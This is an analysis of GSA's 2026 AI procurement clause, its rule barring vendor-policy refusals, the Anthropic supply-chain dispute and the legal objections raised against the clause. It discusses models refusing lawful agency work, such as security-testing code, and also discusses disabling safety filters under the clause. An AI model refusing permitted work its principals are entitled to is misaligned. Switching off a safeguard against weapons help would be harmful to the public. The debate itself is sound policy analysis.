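Under GSA's March draft, the contractor would have granted the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for the duration of the contract. "Royalty-free" meant that the agency would owe no separate license fee, and "non-exclusive" meant that the vendor could still sell the system to others. A vendor can normally close a customer's account if the customer breaks its usage policy, but it could not have withdrawn this license because it was "irrevocable."

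The clause let an agency use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer passport questions could later have used it to pick out travelers for investigation, if the law allowed that. The clause also took precedence over the vendor's terms of service. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that these provisions and the rule on refusals together overrode vendors' safety policies.

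Venable noted that the license would also bind a prime contractor that merely used another company's AI to do its work. For example, a consulting firm with an ordinary chatbot subscription has no right to let an agency use the chatbot for every lawful purpose. Without the developer's agreement, the firm would have been in breach from the start.

The draft let an agency and a vendor revise the license, including the rule on refusals, when they agreed on an order. A vendor could therefore have asked to keep a particular limit, but the agency could have said no.

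### How a model comes to refuse a request

Under the March draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but no one had to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. The exemption matters because a refusal can come from several parts of an LLM system, and only some are easy to change.

| Source of the refusal | How it works | Likely effect of the March draft |
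|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | The vendor would not have to retrain the model |
| The system prompt | Standing instructions tell the model to avoid a subject | The vendor would have to remove the instruction for the agency |
| A filter | Separate software checks the prompt or the answer and blocks it | The vendor would have to switch off or adjust the filter |
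| The account | The vendor suspends a customer that breaks its policy | The irrevocable license would prevent this |

Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interprets the rule similarly, saying it would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering and go beyond what the law requires.

Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that vendors cannot easily separate or disable safety mechanisms built in during training. The exemption answers most of that objection. Without it, a vendor might have had to pay for a separate government model, and training a model to stop refusing one kind of request can change how it responds to others. The exemption does not help an agency employee who sees only that the model has refused, because the same refusal can come from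 the weights or from a system prompt. The agency would usually have to rely on the vendor to identify the source.

Perversely, the exemption could also have given developers determined to keep a limit a reason to train it into the model's weights, because the draft protected only trained-in limits. A trained-in refusal applies to everyone who uses that model, while a vendor can adjust a filter for one customer.

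Ward & Berry also complained that the term "discretionary policies" was unclear. Few US laws require a model to refuse anything, so on a literal reading nearly every safeguard is discretionary. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters on some of its models to block detailed help with chemical and biological weapons. The March draft could have required Anthropic to turn off these filters for a benefits agency that had no use for such help. The filters would still have been useful there, because someone who stole an employee's password could have asked the model for that help.

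GSA probably did not want this result. In the same draft, it reserved the right to test systems for safety and required vendors to report changes that weakened their guardrails. A vendor that switched off a filter to comply with the rule on refusals might have had to report that change. GSA could have avoided the conflict by listing the kinds of limits it objected to, or by requiring vendors to adjust a filter when an agency showed that it was blocking authorized work.

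### The dispute with Anthropic

GSA released the draft on March 6, during a public dispute over this kind of license. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on limiting their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits.

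Negotiations failed, and on February 27 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA then announced that it was removing the company from the Multiple Award Schedule and its USAi service. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or manipulate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the designation under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

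In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that Lin called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked Trump's governmentwide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

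On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to lift its limits, and rejected the claim of retaliation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the same day that Lin's decision remained in effect.

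Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported the request. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

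Anthropic was not completely excluded from GSA's contracts by then. In September, agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user through OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates governmentwide discounts with technology companies. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that Anthropic extended the offer to October 31.

The March draft would have given civilian agencies the kind of license that the Pentagon had failed to get from Anthropic. Its timing made it look like a response to the company. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) introduced it as following the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, and MeriTalk made the same connection. But the draft's heading is dated February, and GSA traces its first version to January, before the final break. GSA may still have had the negotiations with Anthropic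 in mind, since they had lasted for months.

The lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a company, so they will not decide whether GSA may ask for such a license as a contract term, which each vendor can accept or refuse. But the judges had to consider whether a supplier's limits on use make the supplier unreliable, which also matters for the clause.

### The government's reasons

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Civilian agencies face a milder version of this problem. If an agency uses an LLM to sort disaster claims and the vendor suspends its account over a disputed use, people may wait longer for aid. The vendor can also revise its usage policy after the agency has come to rely on the model.

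Usage policies also have to cover millions of customers whom the vendor knows little about. An agency's security team may need an LLM to write attack code for testing the agency's own network, and a filter designed to stop criminals could block that lawful, useful work. Vendors can make exceptions for trusted customers, as Anthropic has done for some government intelligence work since 2024, but the agency then needs the vendor's permission to do its job.

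The broader argument is about democratic accountability. Congress decides what agencies may do, courts can stop them, and voters can replace the officials in charge, but nobody elects AI companies. If a few firms supply the best models, their usage policies could restrict public policy without public debate. One company might object to immigration enforcement, for example, and another to regulating gun sales.

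These are good reasons for wanting a dependable supplier, but they do not all require a license for any lawful purpose. To prevent sudden interruptions, GSA could have required vendors to disclose their use limits before signing, keep those limits unchanged during the contract, and give notice before suspending an account. The agency would then know what it was buying and could choose another product if the limits ruled out work it needed. These requirements would do less to answer the argument about accountability, especially if all the leading vendors had the same limit.

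### Reasons for keeping use limits

Anthropic explained its two limits by saying that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

The first reason applies to civilian work too. A developer has usually tested its model more than any customer, and may know that the model makes serious mistakes in some kinds of work, such as estimating drug doses. A ban on that use protects the public as well as the developer's reputation. The agency could answer that it can run its own tests and that a warning would be enough. This answer is more convincing for a large agency with specialists than for a small office that buys a chatbot from a catalogue.

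The second reason depends on how much the law already forbids. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life. Civil liberties groups, including EPIC and EFF, have long objected to such purchases. Until recently, agencies were limited in what they could do with the records by the labor involved. An LLM can read far more of them than any staff could, which makes some lawful searches practical for the first time, and "any lawful Government purpose" would include those searches.

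A vendor's policy can fill this gap only temporarily, because the company may drop its limit to win a large contract, and an agency can switch to a competitor that never had one. Legislation would protect people whichever model the agency used. But until Congress acts, a rule against refusals removes one of the few existing restraints, and the March draft did not include a replacement.

In her appeals court dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law on supply chain risks does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". An agency can plan around a restriction it has read in the contract, but a hidden one could make a system fail without warning. The March draft treated both alike by prohibiting any refusal based on the vendor's discretionary policies, even a policy the agency knew about when it chose the product.

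### What changed in June

GSA partly addressed the objection in its June draft by limiting the license to the purposes and scope of each contract or order. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about passports could no longer assume that its license covered investigating travelers. It would have to modify the order or place a new one, and the vendor could object or ask for a higher price.

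How much this protects a vendor depends on how the agency writes the order. "Answering public questions about passports" would limit use to a specific task, but "supporting the agency's mission" could include almost everything the agency does. Vendors that set firm limits on how their products are used would have to read the description of the work as carefully as the license.

The June draft still barred vendors from using their own policies to block requests within the scope of the contract. This is easier to defend than the March version, because a vendor that knows the intended use can decide not to bid. If a company agrees to supply an LLM for testing an agency's network, its model should not then refuse to write the test code. The rule is still too broad, because it also covers safeguards unrelated to the agency's work, such as a filter against weapons advice in the passport chatbot.

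A platform provider might be willing to support network testing, but the developer's filter could still block the code, and the provider would be responsible for the refusal.

### The unanswered question in October

It is unconfirmed whether the October text keeps the rule on refusals, or how it is worded if so. Will's news article on the main changes mentions neither that rule nor the license. This is slight evidence that GSA left both much as they were in June, since removing such a disputed rule would have been newsworthy, but a news article does not cover every paragraph of a contract clause.

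*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* establishes that the October clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or visiting a website. If the clause still contains the rule on refusals, a vendor therefore cannot avoid that rule by citing its usage policy. If GSA removed the rule, the result depends on the license. A policy that forbids the work the agency ordered would probably conflict with the license and be overridden, while a ban on unrelated uses might remain valid.

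A vendor that wants to keep a limit on how its model is used should check the license paragraph in GSA's memo, RGO-2026-01, before accepting the clause. It should also raise the limit with the agency before taking an order, because a dispute will be much harder to resolve once agency employees depend on the model.

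## Legal authority, commercial terms and the October adoption

Most commenters asked GSA to rewrite parts of the June draft, but Palantir asked it to withdraw the whole clause. In a letter from the law firm Freshfields, Palantir argued that GSA lacked the power to issue the clause and that the clause's terms conflicted with laws on commercial and defense purchasing. Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar had raised many of the same points at the July session but, as Washington Technology noted, had not asked for withdrawal.

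### GSA's authority to write the clause

Palantir told GSA that the agency had no independent authority to adopt the clause. Kalaskar had said in July that the clause was "not required by statute or any other rule", according to FedScoop.

GSA has a general power to set terms for its contracts. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 directs it to buy goods and services for other agencies and authorizes its administrator to issue regulations for that work. A vendor that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

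Under another statute, 41 U.S.C. 1303, GSA's own purchasing regulations may only carry out governmentwide policies within the agency or meet needs specific to it. Some of the clause fits the first purpose. Under OMB's memo M-25-22, agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent, and under M-26-04 they must add terms on the unbiased AI principles. But neither memo requires GSA to demand notice of a harmful model change within seven days. GSA would have to defend such terms as necessary for running contracts that many agencies share. That defense is plausible, but a court might not accept it for every paragraph of the clause.

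GSA's memo on class deviations also gives Palantir some support. In January, Koses wrote that the deviations could add text to match the FAR overhaul's model language, or "language required via E.O. or OMB memorandum". Much of the AI clause does not obviously fit either description. But a court would probably not strike down the clause for this reason, because the memo is an instruction to GSA's staff.

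The clause is also limited to GSA's contracts, so another agency can still buy an LLM under its own contract with different terms. But in a March 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to consolidate their buying of common goods and services at GSA. The more they do so, the closer the clause will come to a governmentwide rule.

### The major questions doctrine

Palantir also cited the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide an issue of "vast economic and political significance". The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Palantir argued that Congress had not given GSA such authority over LLMs.

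Courts have disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applies to government contracts. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on the same 1949 act. The Fifth Circuit treated the requirement as a major question in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) and kept it blocked. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the doctrine did not apply, but vacated its decision after Biden ended the requirement.

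Palantir would have a weak case even under the Fifth Circuit's approach. The vaccine requirement affected the medical decisions of millions of workers, while GSA's clause mainly concerns how a product the government pays for handles the government's own data. Congress also addressed that subject in the Advancing American AI Act, from which GSA took its March definition of an AI system. It required OMB to develop ways to ensure that AI contracts address the ownership and security of government data. Congress gave that job to OMB rather than GSA, but the law still makes it hard to argue that GSA was acting on a subject Congress had not addressed.

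The doctrine was a better argument against the June draft's neutrality terms, which were plainly political. GSA removed most of those terms in October.

### Customary commercial terms

Palantir's strongest argument relied on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA), which Congress passed partly to let agencies buy ordinary commercial products without adding many special government terms. "To the maximum extent practicable", contracts for those products may contain only clauses that implement laws or executive orders and clauses that are consistent with standard commercial practice. The act places a similar limit on the clauses a prime contractor must pass on to its suppliers.

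In 2016 Palantir persuaded the Court of Federal Claims that the Army had violated FASA by seeking to develop an intelligence system without properly considering whether a commercial product, such as Palantir's, would meet its needs. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2018. But the case did not address which terms an agency may attach when it buys a commercial product.

Several of the June terms are compatible with FASA. The duty to pursue accuracy and neutrality came from an executive order. The ban on using an agency's prompts and documents to train models resembled promises many vendors already make to business customers, who often also require notice of security incidents.

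Other terms are harder to defend. A business customer does not normally own the logs of its vendor's software, and it does not ask the publisher of a free model to sign terms for a contract the publisher has no part in. No executive order required GSA to demand these terms.

GSA could reply that "practicable" gives it some discretion. Before the overhaul, the FAR also let an agency's senior procurement executive, the post Koses holds at GSA, approve additional clauses for commercial purchases.

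Even if a court agreed with Palantir, it would have grounds under FASA to reject only particular paragraphs, not every safeguard for government data. The law therefore supports BSA's request to align the ownership and licensing terms with standard practice more than it supports withdrawing the clause. GSA went some way toward that alignment in October, when it stopped requiring flowdowns to developers that never receive government data and let vendors keep their own material when it appears in an answer.

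### Defense purchases

Under section 1824 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the Defense Department can require contractors to flow a clause down to commercial subcontractors only if the clause is on a list. Section 1821 reserves that list for defense-unique clauses, according to the law firm Wiley's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the department will base the list on statutes, executive orders and acquisition policies. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* describes section 1824 more loosely, as authorizing the Secretary of Defense to limit flowdowns. Section 1822 extends the preference for commercial products to contractors and subcontractors. The preference previously applied only to agency officials.

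BSA cited section 1824 in its comment, and Palantir objected more generally that the clause conflicted with limits on defense clauses. For example, the Army might order a chatbot under a GSA contract, and the clause would require the vendor to pass terms on to the company that hosts the model. If the Army had added this requirement itself, section 1824 would prohibit it unless the clause was on the list of defense-unique terms. A general AI clause from a civilian agency is unlikely to qualify for that list.

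But GSA put the clause into the contract before the Army placed its order. Since section 1824 restricts only the Defense Department, a literal reading would leave the flowdown in force. The vendor could argue that the department should not be able to avoid the limit by ordering through GSA. That argument fits the purpose of the law. GSA could have prevented the dispute by requiring flowdowns on defense orders only if the department's list allowed them, without withdrawing the clause for civilian agencies.

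Palantir also cited a prohibition on "demanding proprietary IP rights as a condition of contract award". Federal law generally prevents the Defense Department from making a vendor give up rights in technical data that the vendor developed entirely at its own expense. The June draft came close to requiring that by giving the government ownership of answers that copied a vendor's reference material. The October definitions mostly solve this problem. The law offers less protection for custom developments, because vendors make them under the contract and often at the government's expense.

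### The overhaul of federal purchasing rules

The clause also seemed to conflict with the administration's effort to shorten the FAR, which began when Trump signed Executive Order 14275 in April 2025. Koses summarizes the order and a related OMB memo as requiring agencies to minimize regulations unless they are based in statute or executive order, "essential to sound procurement", or aligned with the overhaul's model text. Palantir argued that GSA's clause would burden contractors and undermine the goal of more efficient purchasing.

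This is a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one. GSA can argue that protecting agencies' data is essential to sound procurement, and the order, like nearly all executive orders, creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

In July, Kalaskar suggested putting the clause into the FAR overhaul, if the government really needed it, instead of letting GSA act alone. The FAR Council was already turning the overhaul into permanent regulation. In June, FAR Council (2026) announced twelve proposed rules that together cover the entire FAR, with 30 days for comments on each. An AI clause in the FAR would have had a firmer legal basis than one from GSA, and vendors could have learned one set of terms for every agency.

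But a FAR clause would also have applied to purchases outside GSA's contracts, so Palantir could no longer have avoided the terms by selling through other contracts. Ward & Berry predicted in their analysis of the March draft that GSA's clause could become a model for other agencies and eventually enter the FAR and its defense supplement anyway.

### When the clause conflicts with a vendor's terms

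A commercial software contract can contain government clauses, the vendor's license and an online policy that the vendor updates every few months. These often conflict, so the government's standard commercial terms set an order of precedence. The schedule of supplies and services, which describes what the government is buying, comes first, and the vendor's license agreement ranks much lower.

GSA used this ranking to override vendors' terms. In the June draft, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained, GSA declared the AI clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, and it had done the same in March. This put the clause above the vendor's license and many of the government's own standard clauses.

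Since 2018, GSA's standard commercial terms have made some common provisions in vendors' licenses unenforceable, such as automatic renewals and promises that the government will cover the vendor's legal losses. The AI clause extends this approach to how vendors handle data and manage their models.

The Coalition wanted the clause to override only vendor terms that directly concern the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. GSA did not adopt this limit. The October text still overrides "any conflicting" vendor terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

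The clause still affects only "conflicting" terms, so the rest of a vendor's agreement stays in place. The next table shows how the October text would apply to some invented terms.

| Vendor's standard term | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may not benchmark the product | Overridden | The government may run its own tests |
| The vendor may change the model without telling customers | Partly overridden | The vendor must report changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance |
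| The vendor never owes more than one month's fees | Overridden for decommissioning costs | The vendor may owe up to 25 percent of the order after a termination for cause |
| Clicking "I agree" accepts the vendor's latest policy | Overridden where the policy conflicts with the clause | The October text expressly covers click-through terms |
| Customers must name an account administrator | Remains in force | Nothing in the clause appears to conflict with it |

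The first three rows show why the Coalition's limit would have been too narrow. A ban on benchmarking does not directly concern data confidentiality, so the vendor could have kept the ban and prevented the government from testing the model.

The Coalition's other, better-founded concern was that the clause would override a contractor's negotiated agreements with LLM providers. The clause can't strictly do that, because it ranks documents only within the contract between the government and the prime contractor. But the provider's terms still bind the contractor, so the contractor may owe the agency something the provider has not agreed to supply.

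### Warnings that agencies would buy elsewhere

Freshfields wrote that Palantir expected its government customers "to turn to non-GSA contract vehicles" for its most valuable AI products. That shift would weaken GSA's effort to bring more purchasing into its own contracts.

Palantir's prediction is credible because the company already has a major way to sell to the government outside GSA. In 2025, the Army combined dozens of Palantir contracts into an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The defense authorization act also makes other routes easier, including commercial solutions openings, in which a defense agency describes a need and companies propose commercial products to meet it. Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA* (2026) explains that section 1823 lets the department use these openings for commercial products and services generally, when previously it could use them only for "innovative"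 ones.

These alternatives also give Palantir a reason to emphasize the danger. Palantir loses nothing by warning GSA, and GSA is likely to listen because it wants to handle more purchases. If GSA had withdrawn the clause, Palantir could have kept its usual terms in both places.

Microsoft warned in its comment (GSA-GSAR-2026-0331-0068) that vendors might sell outside GSA's contracts. In September 2025, GSA had announced a OneGov agreement with Microsoft that covered its office software, cloud services and Copilot assistant. Moving sales of such widely used products to separate agency contracts would be expensive for Microsoft and its customers. But Microsoft also had a strong interest in lighter terms, because a clause covering Copilot could affect much of its government business. The October text covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools, which include Copilot.

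The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an association of technology companies that sell to the government, gave a more cautious warning after GSA adopted the clause. Its executive director, Ross Nodurft, told Will that the October text had "many improvements" but that several areas "could hamper technology companies from participating in the public sector marketplace". He did not predict that any particular company would leave. The association's members want easier access to government customers, and a formal rulemaking is still ahead, so it has good reason to keep asking for changes.

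None of these warnings includes evidence that a vendor had already left. They are most believable for large defense suppliers and least believable for small companies whose main route to federal customers is the Schedule. Vendors that left GSA's contracts would also keep some obligations when selling to civilian agencies, because OMB's memos on training data and the unbiased AI principles would still apply. They might avoid GSA's flowdowns and its cap on decommissioning costs, but another agency could write worse terms.

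### The October adoption

GSA announced the final text on September 28, eight weeks after comments closed, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it in new contracts from October 19. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final text included changes some industry groups had requested.

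GSA presented the new text as a response to the comments. A spokesperson told Will that the agency was trying to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations and improve "commercial workability". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the new text a significant improvement on the drafts. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to Will's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment.

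Vendors could not easily compare the October text with the drafts. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison when it changes its regulations by deviation. Koses's memo encourages contractors and the public to use AI tools to find the differences.

#### What a deviation can do

A class deviation gives GSA most of the practical effect of a new regulation without a final rule. A vendor that signs a contract containing the clause has agreed to be bound by it, and the government can use its ordinary contract remedies if the vendor breaches the clause.

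However, a deviation cannot override a statute or bind a company that has neither signed a contract containing the clause nor accepted its terms from another contractor.

Deviations have been a normal part of the FAR overhaul. According to SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update*, 24 agencies used them to adopt new rules for buying commercial products and services before the government finished formal rulemaking. GSA's AI clause is less typical because it adds a long list of duties, while the overhaul is meant to cut regulation.

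GSA may also have to show that it gave the public enough notice. The general federal law on rulemaking exempts government contracts, but under 41 U.S.C. 1707, a purchasing policy that significantly affects contractors cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment, unless urgent circumstances justify a temporary exception.

GSA published the June draft 124 days before October 19, so it can argue that it gave vendors more time than the law requires. A challenger could respond that GSA called the June text a draft for feedback, then adopted a different version without publishing it for comment. This objection would be strongest for additions that the June draft gave vendors little reason to expect, such as the coverage of word processors with built-in assistants, and weaker for changes that commenters had asked for.

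#### The formal rule still to come

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a formal rulemaking is expected to follow, including publication in the Federal Register. GSA has not announced dates for the rulemaking. Until then, vendors can send feedback through GSA's website for the GSAR overhaul.

GSA could change the AI clause now in force when it writes the formal rule, after seeing how contracting officers apply it. The FAR Council made "some notable changes", according to Covington, when it proposed a permanent version of its temporary rules on negotiated contracts this autumn. Vendors that want GSA to change the clause would therefore make a stronger case with examples of delayed orders, refused flowdowns and higher prices than with their predictions from August.

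### What vendors have done since October 19

As of early December 2026, no vendor is publicly known to have refused the clause or challenged it in court. The clearest evidence of vendors' behavior is indirect and comes from GSA's OneGov agreements.

Konkel (2026) reported on October 23, in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, that (US)AI, a Maryland company, would offer agencies discounts on software licenses and pilot projects through September 2028. Four days later, GSA announced an expanded agreement with Anthropic that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI had signed a new OneGov deal in September, before the clause became mandatory.

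Anthropic's agreement is the most informative of these because the company had already lost government business by refusing to drop its usage limits. Its decision to expand its work with GSA eight days after the effective date suggests that it did not regard the clause as a reason to leave. But the agreements do not prove that either vendor accepted the October text. Neither Wilkinson nor Konkel mentions the clause, and GSA may have negotiated different terms or handled Anthropic's deal as a change to an existing contract.

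Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, should provide a larger test because existing Schedule holders will have to decide whether to accept the related mass modification. GSA planned a webinar for vendors on October 26. In April, when GSA still expected to add the clause through Refresh 32, the law firm Bradley (2026) warned that contractors would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts. Jones Walker also expected contractors to have 60 days after final adoption.

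If GSA sent the modification on November 6 and allowed 60 days, the deadline would be January 5, 2027. Most contract holders will probably accept, but this will be weak evidence that the terms are workable, because a furniture company that sells no AI can accept a self-deleting clause with almost no burden. Vendors that sell LLM products, especially those that depend on another developer's model, are the ones to watch. Some of them may sign and then decline orders that require the LLM, and GSA could miss this if it counts only accepted modifications.

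Companies that want to challenge the clause in court may have to act before they sign. A bidder can ask the Court of Federal Claims to review a solicitation term it considers unlawful, but it generally loses that chance if it knew about the problem and waited until after bidding closed. Palantir has sued in that court before, and it could test the arguments in its letter there if GSA issues a new solicitation containing the clause.
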